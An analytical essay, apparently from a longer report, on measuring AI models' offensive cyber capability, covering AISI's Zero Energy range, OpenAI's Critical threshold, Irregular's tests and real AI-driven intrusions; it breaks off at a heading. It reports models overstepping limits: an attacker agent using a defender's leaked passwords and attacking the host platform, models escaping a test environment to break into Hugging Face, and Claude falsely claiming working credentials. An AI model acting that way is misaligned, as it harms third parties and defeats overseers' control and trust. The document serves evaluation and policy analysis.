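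Nobody knows what share of companies are poorly defended, and CISA's two cases can't be used to estimate it, because organisations that ask for a test may differ from those that don't. A badly run security team is also not the same as no team. The government organisation's staff missed experts who set off mostly minor alerts, but they might have noticed thousands of password guesses.

An undefended range is therefore most informative when a model fails it, because a model that can't finish without defenders present would rarely finish with them. Exceptions are possible because defenders sometimes create new openings, as the Opus defender did when its new passwords ended up in the logs. Success on an undefended range is enough to raise concern for small firms and careless large ones, but it can't establish that a model meets a threshold like Meta's, which concerns a well-protected corporate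 network.

### The cost of a defended test, and the problem of repeating it

AI defenders are much cheaper than human ones. On MHBench, the Opus agent that controlled all 30 machines of Enterprise A cost $1.31 for the session, and using a separate agent for every machine cost $63. Four analysts at $100 an hour would have cost about $4,800 to defend the company range for its 12-hour session. A hundred such runs would cost $480,000, compared with about $8,500 for AISI to run Opus 4.6 a hundred times on an undefended range.

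Realistic exercises can also take far longer than 12 hours. In exercises like the one it ran at the federal agency, CISA starts with a long attack that the defenders don't know about, partly to measure how long an intruder could stay hidden. Such a test needs the organisation's consent and someone inside who can keep the secret.

Human teams also learn where the attacker got in during one session, so the attacker faces a better-informed team in the next. Testers can bring in a new team each time, but the teams differ in skill, so a new model might score better only because it faced weaker defenders.

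On the company range, the number of machines lost went from 6 to 11 when the defending model changed but the attacker, the network and the defender's instructions stayed the same. On Enterprise A, the attacker captured either 21 flags or none, depending on where the researchers placed the defender. Effects this large could easily hide the difference between two attacking models.

More runs solve only part of this problem. Twenty runs against each of five teams give a good estimate of how the model does against those five, but a sixth team could be much better or worse at defending.

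*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* treats changing defenders as an advantage, because a test stays difficult if attackers and defenders improve together. That suits training, but it makes the score a bad measure of progress. For example, an attacking model might win half its sessions in 2026, and its successor might win half against a newer defender in 2027. The score would be the same even if the successor would beat the old defender nine times in ten.

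Testers could avoid this by keeping one defender fixed, including its model, instructions, access and head start. An open-weight model would suit this role because its developer couldn't later alter or withdraw it. Frydman and colleagues instead fixed the attacker so that they could attribute any change in the result to the new settings, but this meant the attacker could not adapt to the defences. A fixed defender has a similar weakness, since developers could tune an attacker to its behaviour. Testers would need to keep some defenders private and run each new model against a current defender as well as the old one.

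Adding a defender also creates new ways for a test to go wrong. In one session, the attacker found the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords, on a machine they shared and used them to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines to remove this shortcut. When defences blocked the attacker, it sometimes attacked the platform that hosted the range, until the researchers put the platform off limits.

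## Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted way in

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much better secured than The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and its builders did not plant a route to the objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run without human help.

A setup mistake let the models reach parts of the network they should have had to break into first. The results are strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold, but the results don't show that either model could have broken in from outside.

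### The simulated company

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, helped review the security architecture. The project also included threat modelling, or working out how an attacker might get in and choosing defences accordingly.

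The network has three parts, for corporate work, systems management, and research. Each has its own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so an intruder who gains administrator rights in one part still has to find a way into the others.

Several protections make that harder. A single sign-on system covers many services, which leaves fewer passwords to steal. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated machine, so an infected office computer can't capture their login details. Machines sign or encrypt the messages they exchange, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter or read them. Security software automatically blocks suspicious programs, but nobody reads or responds to its alerts.

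The models started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no login details for the network. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the network's research part by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for that part. AISI gave them only this objective.

### Every completed run succeeded

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the true success rate | Median time | Median cost |
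|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

The intervals use the Wilson formula, as for The Last Ones. Both Astra results are good enough to establish that the model succeeds more than half the time, unlike any of the results listed for The Last Ones.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving it out is reasonable, although faults are more likely to interrupt long runs, and a long run may be going badly. Counting it as a failure would change the interval to between 65% and 99%, still well above half.

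GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed for each run on The Last Ones, so a larger token budget can't explain why it beat a harder range. Its tokens cost more, at about $2.30 per million compared with 85 cents for Claude Opus 4.6. Even at that price, 73.1 million tokens cost about $168, which is very little for anyone trying to steal a company's research.

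The headlines were about the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took almost three times as long. The fastest time still matters, because an attacker could start twelve copies of the model at once and stop them all when the first succeeds. That would cost roughly $600 if the copies did not interfere with one another and each spent money at the same rate as the fastest run.

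Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. To compare the model with people, AISI would need a human team to attack the same network.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, so a better model could improve only on time and cost. For example, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but the newer one cost about 60% less.

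### Why GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt. AISI acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Better software around the model might have helped too, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5 in Booz Allen's test.

Sol was already good at individual hacking tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it averaged 94% on short network-attack challenges, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. That gap would grow over a long attack, because a model with a 94% chance of completing each of 20 tasks in a row would complete all 20 only 29% of the time.

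That may not be the whole explanation. A model can be very good at tasks with known solutions and still fail when it has to invent a technique, which AISI believes the Astra models did.

### What AISI means by original security research

Suppose a service rejects every published attack. A model that knows only those attacks will repeat them or give up. A security researcher will instead study how the service decides what to trust, guess at a case its designers overlooked and run a small experiment to check. If the guess is wrong, the result may suggest a better one. If it is right, the researcher may still have to write a new program to exploit the flaw.

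AISI wrote that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It said their work drew on cryptography, communication protocols and the inner workings of operating systems.

Someone may already have thought of the techniques described as "original". Checking would require comparing them with everything security researchers have published, and even that would miss any known only to spy agencies or criminals. The models' ability to devise a technique when the familiar ones failed matters more for judging the danger.

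AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, probably both because models have become better at research and because those ranges didn't require it, since a model could finish by finding weaknesses that the builders had planted. Sol's failures on the same range support the first explanation, but AISI has not yet reported results for other companies' models on Zero Energy. Claude Mythos 5.2 might have done the same kind of research if AISI had tested it there.

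### Why an unplanned path is stronger evidence

Most ranges have a route their builders know. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises the company's standard ranges as having "known completion paths" in every scenario. With a known path, testers can be sure the task is possible and can score a model step by step.

Planting weaknesses also makes the task easier than a real intrusion. The builders have to choose weaknesses they already understand, which a model may have read about in training. They also arrange the weaknesses so that each leads to the next. If a model finds a password in a file on such a range, the password probably has a use, but at a real company it may have stopped working years ago.

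On Zero Energy, specialists tried to remove attack paths instead of planting one. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can discover and exploit a path by themselves in such a network. A model that succeeds has found something the designers missed or thought too difficult to exploit, which is much closer to what an intruder has to do at a well-run company than finding a planted path is.

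Without a planted path, failure is harder to interpret. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or the network had no route to find. The Astra models' success shows that at least one route existed under the test's conditions, so Sol's failure was not due to the lack of one.

Two limits remain. The models may have guessed that the exercise had a solution, which would have given them a reason to persist for 40 hours. Also, all 23 successes were on the same network. If every run depended on the same oversight by the builders, the results would show that the models can reliably exploit that oversight, but they would be much weaker evidence of how the models would perform on a network designed by someone else.

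### The router error

AISI has publicly described one oversight of its own, a mistake in the range's router settings that let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal services and the servers that control accounts without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI concluded that the models had effectively started from assumed compromise, although they still had no login details.

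One could argue that the models deserve credit anyway. Real companies misconfigure routers, and an intruder who notices has found a real way in. The models got no account or password from the error and still had to work out how to use it. On this view, the error was another unplanned path, and the models used it as a good human attacker would have.

That argument shows convincingly that the models can break into a network with a badly configured router, but AISI wanted to know whether they could break into one that follows good practice. The mistake let them bypass the network's outer layer of defence. The NCSC helped review the architecture, but the error was in how the router was configured.

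The error also means that the success rates don't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed from outside with the router set up correctly. That rate could be 50%, if the model got past the outward-facing machines half the time and then always finished, or zero, if it never got past them. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with either figure, and a thousand more runs with the same error would not help distinguish between them.

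### Other conditions that made the range easier

AISI turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because it did not work well on the range, where virtual machines ran inside other virtual machines. This may make the result look better than it would on a company network with the feature turned on, particularly since the objective was itself to recover a login secret. The size of the effect depends on whether the models stole such secrets from machines they had captured. If they did not, the feature's absence may have made no difference.

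The software on the range had only the security updates available before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The models could therefore have used flaws that the software's makers had since fixed. This probably helped the models, but it was not unrealistic, since many companies take months to install updates. In response to the results, the NCSC urged organisations to install updates within hours on systems exposed to the internet.

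The lack of a response team probably helped the models more. GPT-6.2 Astra spent a median of more than 15 hours experimenting on the company's systems. At the water organisation that CISA attacked, staff isolated the compromised workstations within 20 minutes.

A response team would also make speed much more important. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance of noticing and removing the intruder in each hour of an attack. An attacker that needs t hours then has a 0.9ᵗ chance of finishing.

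| Run | Time needed | Chance of finishing before removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run | 5.3 hours | 57% |
| Median GPT-6.2 Astra run | 15.4 hours | 20% |
| Median GPT-6 Astra run | 42.6 hours | 1% |

The 10% figure is invented, and a noisy attacker might face a far higher risk. But the calculation illustrates how two models with perfect scores on Zero Energy could perform very differently against a company that monitors its network.

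There is also little sign that the newer models are better at hiding. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, and Sol averaged 51%, so GPT-6 Astra's success on a range that Sol never solved must have come mostly from other abilities.

The objective was also narrow, since the models had to recover one secret and AISI told them which one. A spy would have to work out which research was valuable, copy it out and perhaps keep access for months. The task was therefore easier than a complete theft, though perhaps not by much on an unwatched network, because someone who controls the research part's main administrator account can open almost anything on its Windows machines.

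### Conditions that made it harder or could go either way

The range had no internet access. This made the task harder than it would be for a real attacker, who could look up manuals, download tools and read about flaws discovered after the models were trained. It also made the result easier to trust, because the models could not search for someone else's solution.

The range had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that build up in most companies. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, so a model had less to explore and was less likely to lose track, but it also had fewer weaknesses to find. With no real users, the model couldn't trick anyone into opening a malicious link.

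Zero Energy's lack of cloud services is its hardest limitation to assess. AISI noted that most organisations now rely on cloud providers to manage logins, and that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. The models' skill with Zero Energy's systems may not transfer well to cloud systems, but they might also find cloud systems easier, and a test on one kind of network can't show which.

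AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. As in the comparison with Kimi K3, this is suitable for testing what the models can do, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could achieve. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work and additional vetting for people who want broader access.

That protection may be temporary. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. Criminals could then use such a model without safeguards, as AISI did.

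### A floor for the models, but not for real attacks

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra already scored 12 out of 12, so it could improve only by finishing faster or succeeding on harder networks.

This is a reasonable reading of the models' abilities. AISI tested them soon after building the range, so it had little time to find the best way to prompt them on it. Testers often find a model can do more once they learn how to use it.

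But even if AISI has underestimated the models' abilities, its results are not a floor for their success against real companies, because the router error, the missing protection and the absence of defenders all made Zero Energy easier than the network it was meant to represent. GPT-6.2 Astra could do much worse than 100% on a well-monitored network with the outer layer intact.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that this did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two evaluations seem to disagree about the same model, but AISI and Irregular may be using the word differently. Zero Energy, which has a misconfigured router and an important protection turned off, is hardened compared with The Last Ones but may not be fully hardened by Irregular's standard.

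The NCSC takes a middle position. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, as quoted by KBY Technologies, it warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

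That seems about right. If the models can take over a carefully designed network from a foothold, they can probably take over many carelessly designed ones. The NCSC's point about detection is less reassuring for small firms that have nobody to read alerts.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The low cost suggests that the models could save an expert a lot of time and money, since $168 buys less than two hours of a security consultant's time at $100 an hour. But nobody can calculate the saving without knowing how long the expert would need.

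### Which stages of an intrusion the models completed

| Stage | Did the runs demonstrate it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in from outside | No | The router error let the models go around the outward-facing machines |
| Exploring the internal network | Yes | AISI gave them only the objective |
| Gaining accounts and higher privileges | Yes | They started with no login details and obtained the main administrator's secret |
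| Lateral movement | In part | They worked across several systems, but the error let them reach some of these directly |
| Taking control of the research systems | Yes | This was the objective |
| Copying out the research | No | The objective did not include it |
| Staying hidden and keeping access | No | Nobody was looking for them |

The result counts as end-to-end success if the stated starting position is an attacker who can reach the internal services but has no account, and the objective is administrative control. The models completed every stage between those points without help. It does not count as end-to-end success from outside, because AISI mistakenly did part of the attacker's work.

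This is still a considerable advance on The Last Ones, which also started the models inside the network but had weak defences and a planted route. AISI says the new result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical".

### Testing the way in separately

For the next version of the range, AISI plans to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This would separate two quantities that the current result mixes together:

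chance of success from outside = chance of breaking in × chance of finishing after breaking in

If a model succeeded in 90% of runs with a foothold and 30% of runs from outside, its chance of breaking in would be roughly one in three, so the outer layer would be stopping most attacks. If the two rates were equal, the outer layer would be stopping almost none, and companies would have to rely on detecting intruders inside.

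The division is only approximate. The foothold that AISI provides may be better or worse than one a model would gain itself, and a model that has used 50 million tokens getting in has fewer left for the rest of the attack. AISI could check this by recording when each run that starts outside first gets in, and comparing what happens next with the runs that began with a foothold.

Twelve runs from each position would reveal only large differences. If a model succeeded in all 12 runs from inside and 9 from outside, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in five. If it succeeded in only 7 from outside, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance less than one time in 25.

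Failure in the outside test may again be hard to interpret. If no model gets in, the outer layer may be too strong for current models, or it may have no exploitable weakness. A skilled human team could help distinguish these cases by attacking the same range from the same position. If the team got in and the models did not, people would still have an advantage at that stage. The team's time and cost would also provide the human baseline that AISI's ranges have so far lacked.

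## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the evidence for it

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety policy. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. Three months later, AISI wrote that the model's success on Zero Energy supported the rating.

A model earns the Critical rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many important systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish. OpenAI relied mostly on evidence of the first ability, from attacks on individual products such as a web browser, while a cyber range mainly tests the second. How strongly Zero Energy supports the rating depends on whether its network was "hardened", a word that OpenAI, AISI and the security company Irregular may use differently.

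### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High and Critical levels by the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

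For cybersecurity, each level has two alternative conditions.

| Level | Finding and exploiting flaws | Carrying out whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Automates end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention | Devises and executes novel end-to-end attacks on "hardened" targets, given only a high-level goal |

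A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is roughly one whose owners have added protections and removed easy ways in, but OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" in its table of thresholds.

A model would be Critical if it could find zero-days in many important products, even if it couldn't navigate any company network, or if it could take over hardened networks by new methods, even without ever finding a zero-day. Another example OpenAI gives of such novelty is a new way of communicating with captured machines.

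For whole attacks, the Critical threshold differs from High mainly in that it adds the word "novel" and drops the word "reasonably". A model does not meet the Critical condition if it repeats well-known techniques on a hardened network, or if it invents techniques but can only beat a moderately secure network.

A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High cyber threshold vague. It also objected that the threshold requires automation, although AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. This objection applies better to the Critical threshold than to High. OpenAI's definition of High covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, "including by" automation, so a model could also qualify by removing them in other ways. But a model that let experts attack four times as many companies would not be Critical if it could neither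 find zero-days nor complete an attack alone.

### From "cannot rule out" to a rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

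"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker statement than a Critical rating. A company that sees a 20% chance that its model is Critical can't rule it out, but wouldn't rate it Critical. Acting on the weaker standard was sensible because the policy requires safeguards during development, and waiting for firm evidence would have left the model poorly protected during testing. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

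On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day. OpenAI's September documents use the 2025 wording of the Critical threshold, so the rating is based on the definition in the table.

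OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before the model's release. It explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated this explanation on the day of release. OpenAI did not attribute the rating to one condition, but the explanation paraphrases the first condition and does not mention end-to-end attacks.

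### Finding and exploiting unknown flaws

Most of the evidence for the first condition is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in the V8 browser engine on which Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code. This is weaker evidence for the rating than it sounds, because the model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so the benchmark tests exploitation without discovery. A model also gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 56% chance of success, a model would have an even chance of a perfect score.

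OpenAI suspected that Astra had also learned some of the answers in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that instead. To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days.

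OpenAI also wrote 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one.

The best evidence comes from two longer tests, in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. OpenAI's security experts supervised the tests for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work.

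Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

The browser mistake and AISI's router error on Zero Energy both made the target weaker than the testers intended. OpenAI resolved the doubt about its result by repeating the test on the real product. The browser result is more reliable because AISI has not yet reported a repeat with the router set up correctly.

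However, two products are hardly "many", and even with the phones and cloud databases in Irregular's tests, the list covers only a handful of product types. OpenAI's case also requires treating a browser and a kernel as "critical systems", which is reasonable because hospitals, banks and power companies all run such software. OpenAI withheld the products' names and settings to protect systems that may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but outsiders can't check how hardened the targets were without those details.

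On balance, there is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some very well-protected software without expert help. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can do this in many such systems is a plausible extrapolation.

### Irregular's tests

OpenAI also hired Irregular to do part of the assessment, testing GPT-6 Astra on three sets of challenges without access to the public internet. In FrontierCyber, a model tries to attack real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests long attacks with several stages. The Atomic Challenges are short tasks that each test one kind of skill.

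| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
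| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that let the model run commands on the server. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. The difference in severity matters because OpenAI's first condition covers flaws "of all severity levels".

Irregular grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite challenges probably are harder, though, because Astra failed all seven, which would happen only 3% of the time if it had the same 39% chance on each as on the Hard ones. The Wilson interval for Astra's true success rate on Elite challenges is still wide, running from zero to 35%.

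CyScenarioBench is the closest of these tests to a cyber range, so it was the main evidence OpenAI had for the second condition when it made the rating. The cyber section of the system card lists no range run by OpenAI itself. Astra solved three more scenarios than Sol on this benchmark, and it was more reliable on those it could solve at all, with an average success rate of about 66% compared with Sol's 45%. That makes it a much better attacker over long sequences, but a good score doesn't establish that the targets were hardened or the methods new.

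The evasion score was almost unchanged. Astra had perfect scores in the other two Atomic categories, so the two challenges it never solved, out of 22, must have tested evasion. However, neither Critical condition mentions detection, so OpenAI could rate a model Critical even if a competent security team would notice it within minutes.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

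### How well Zero Energy fits the second condition

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, so OpenAI did not use them in the case it made in September. They are still the most direct test so far of whether Astra can devise and carry out a whole attack.

The models started with only an objective, which fits OpenAI's requirement of a high-level goal fairly well. AISI named the exact secret to recover, so the goal was more specific than "steal the company's research", but the models had to find their own route. AISI also believes the models devised their own techniques, as the word "novel" requires.

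"End-to-end" fits less well because the router error let the models bypass the outer layer of the network. However, OpenAI's wording doesn't specify where an attack has to start.

The most important question is whether the network was hardened. If it was only "reasonably hardened", taking it over is evidence for a High rating, which OpenAI had already given the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* describes more threat modelling and design review than most companies do, which supports calling the target "hardened". However, the network the models actually attacked had a misconfigured router and a disabled protection for login secrets, which counts against the label. Thesis9 also points out that no security team was monitoring the network, although a system can be hardened without being monitored.

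It is fair to call the network's design "hardened", but the network as built is better described as "reasonably hardened". The results are therefore strong evidence that both Astra models meet the High condition for whole attacks, and moderate evidence that they meet the Critical condition.

Sol's results add some support for the rating. OpenAI rated Sol High and both Astra models Critical. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every attempt, while the Astra models succeeded in every completed run. This is what we would expect if the range separated High models from Critical ones. With only three models, all from one company, it could also be a coincidence. Sol might also have succeeded with more time.

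### Do AISI and Irregular disagree?

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened network, but Irregular found that it couldn't beat fully hardened targets. If they meant the same thing by "hardened", one of them would have to be wrong about the model or have tested it badly.

They were probably describing different things. The targets in FrontierCyber are individual products, and a hardened product resists attack even by someone who studies it closely. In a hardened network, the owners have set up many products so that an intruder who captures one machine can't easily reach the others. An intruder may be able to take over such a network without breaking its strongest product, for example by finding two systems that trust each other more than they should, so Astra could fail on every fully hardened product and still succeed on Zero Energy.

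The word "fully" also suggests a higher standard. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI planned ranges that would be both hardened and defended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI evidently regarded hardening and defence as separate properties. If Irregular expects a fully hardened target to have every normal protection working, Zero Energy would not qualify.

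Irregular could settle most of this by grading Zero Energy on its own difficulty scale. If it graded the range as Hard, a level at which Astra solved 39% of challenges, AISI's result would be consistent with Irregular's. If it graded the range as Elite, the two results would be hard to reconcile, and researchers would need to find out what had helped the model in one test or hindered it in the other.

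OpenAI's and Irregular's results are harder to reconcile, because both tested Astra on a browser. In OpenAI's test, the model escaped the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. Irregular switched off the sandbox for its browser challenge and noted that a complete attack would need a separate way to escape it. If an official browser release with its normal protections counts as fully hardened, Astra beat a fully hardened target in OpenAI's test but never did so in Irregular's tests.

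Differences in test conditions could explain this even if OpenAI and Irregular use their terms the same way. OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of subagents and 41 hours in total. Irregular kept the model off the public internet, and its summary doesn't state any time or token limits. Larger budgets turned failures into successes on The Last Ones, and they may do the same in tests against browsers.

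So there is little evidence that AISI and Irregular disagree about the model. Both conclusions can be true if Astra can take over many carefully built networks but fails against the best-protected individual products, at least under Irregular's conditions.

### The same evidence under Meta's and Amazon's thresholds

The same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of company policies, Meta's threshold includes an automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, while Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker.

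| Threshold | Attacks on the browser and operating system | Takeover of Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Met | Met |
| OpenAI, Critical | Met, if the products tested stand for "many" | Met only if the network counts as hardened |
| Meta | Not met | Close, but the models did not break in from outside |
| Amazon | Suggestive, with no comparison between attackers | Suggestive, with no comparison between attackers |

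OpenAI's best evidence does almost nothing to show that a model meets Meta's threshold. An attack on a browser might give an intruder control of one employee's computer, but the threshold requires the compromise of a whole network. Zero Energy is much more relevant, and the models would probably meet the threshold if they succeeded there again with the router fixed and the missing protection turned on. Meta's wording doesn't mention novelty, so a model could meet the threshold using only published techniques.

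Amazon's threshold concerns how much a model would add to a person's abilities. Neither the browser attack nor the range run can establish this, because neither included a moderately skilled attacker working without AI. Amazon also doesn't define "material", which would remain a problem even with perfect data.

OpenAI's own policy uses both approaches. Its High threshold for biology is defined by uplift, covering models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The cyber thresholds specify neither an attacker nor a baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, describes the cyber risk partly as lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors, which is closer to uplift.

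In its threat modelling for Astra, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time or cost that an intrusion requires. But the cyber tests in the system card measure the model without a human attacker. The closest thing to a cost comparison is Irregular's estimate that, at the same price per token, each successful solution would cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. This estimate compares two models, and an attacker's saving over working without AI could be much larger or much smaller.

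The rating also describes what Astra can do with access that most people don't have. OpenAI limits the model's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers and a programme for defensive work. It also reports that the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

Suppose a moderately skilled attacker has a 5% chance of taking over a certain network alone, and Astra always succeeds once it is running on the task. If the attacker has an 80% chance of getting it to run without refusals, the uplift is 0.8 × (100% − 5%), or 76 percentage points. If safeguards cut that chance to 5%, the uplift is less than five points, but Astra would still be Critical.

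## AI intrusions into real systems

AI agents have broken into real organisations as well as simulated ones. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

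These events confirm that the skills that models show on cyber ranges carry over to real networks, at least those with ordinary configuration mistakes. They are much weaker evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because failed attacks rarely become public.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

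Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to an attack, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

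If AI does 80% of the work, the same staff could run up to five times as many attacks, and if it does 90%, up to ten times as many. That would be a large volume uplift, in Murray and colleagues' terms. But AI's share of the work doesn't measure how often it would succeed alone. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of six stages, so it finishes all six 26% of the time. If a person can briefly step in and rescue half of the failures at each stage, the chance of completing a stage rises to 90% and the chance of finishing all six roughly doubles, to 53%.

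Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these unreliable claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. On a cyber range, such claims don't raise a model's score if the testers check whether it reached the objective.

The campaign was therefore not an end-to-end success by AI. But the approvals may have been a formality, since spies would want control over a sensitive operation even if the agent didn't need their help. Settling this would require knowing how often the operators rejected or corrected Claude's plans, and Anthropic has not published that.

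No model completed The Last Ones range until April 2026, seven months after the campaign. A model that failed on a range in 2025 could therefore still be useful to skilled attackers, who could get it past the points where it would otherwise have stalled.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It named no victims, did not describe their defences, and could see only what the group did with Claude. A company has little reason to invent the misuse of its own product, so the basic account is credible. The 80% to 90% figure is less certain because it depends on what Anthropic counted as work.

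### The intrusion at Hugging Face

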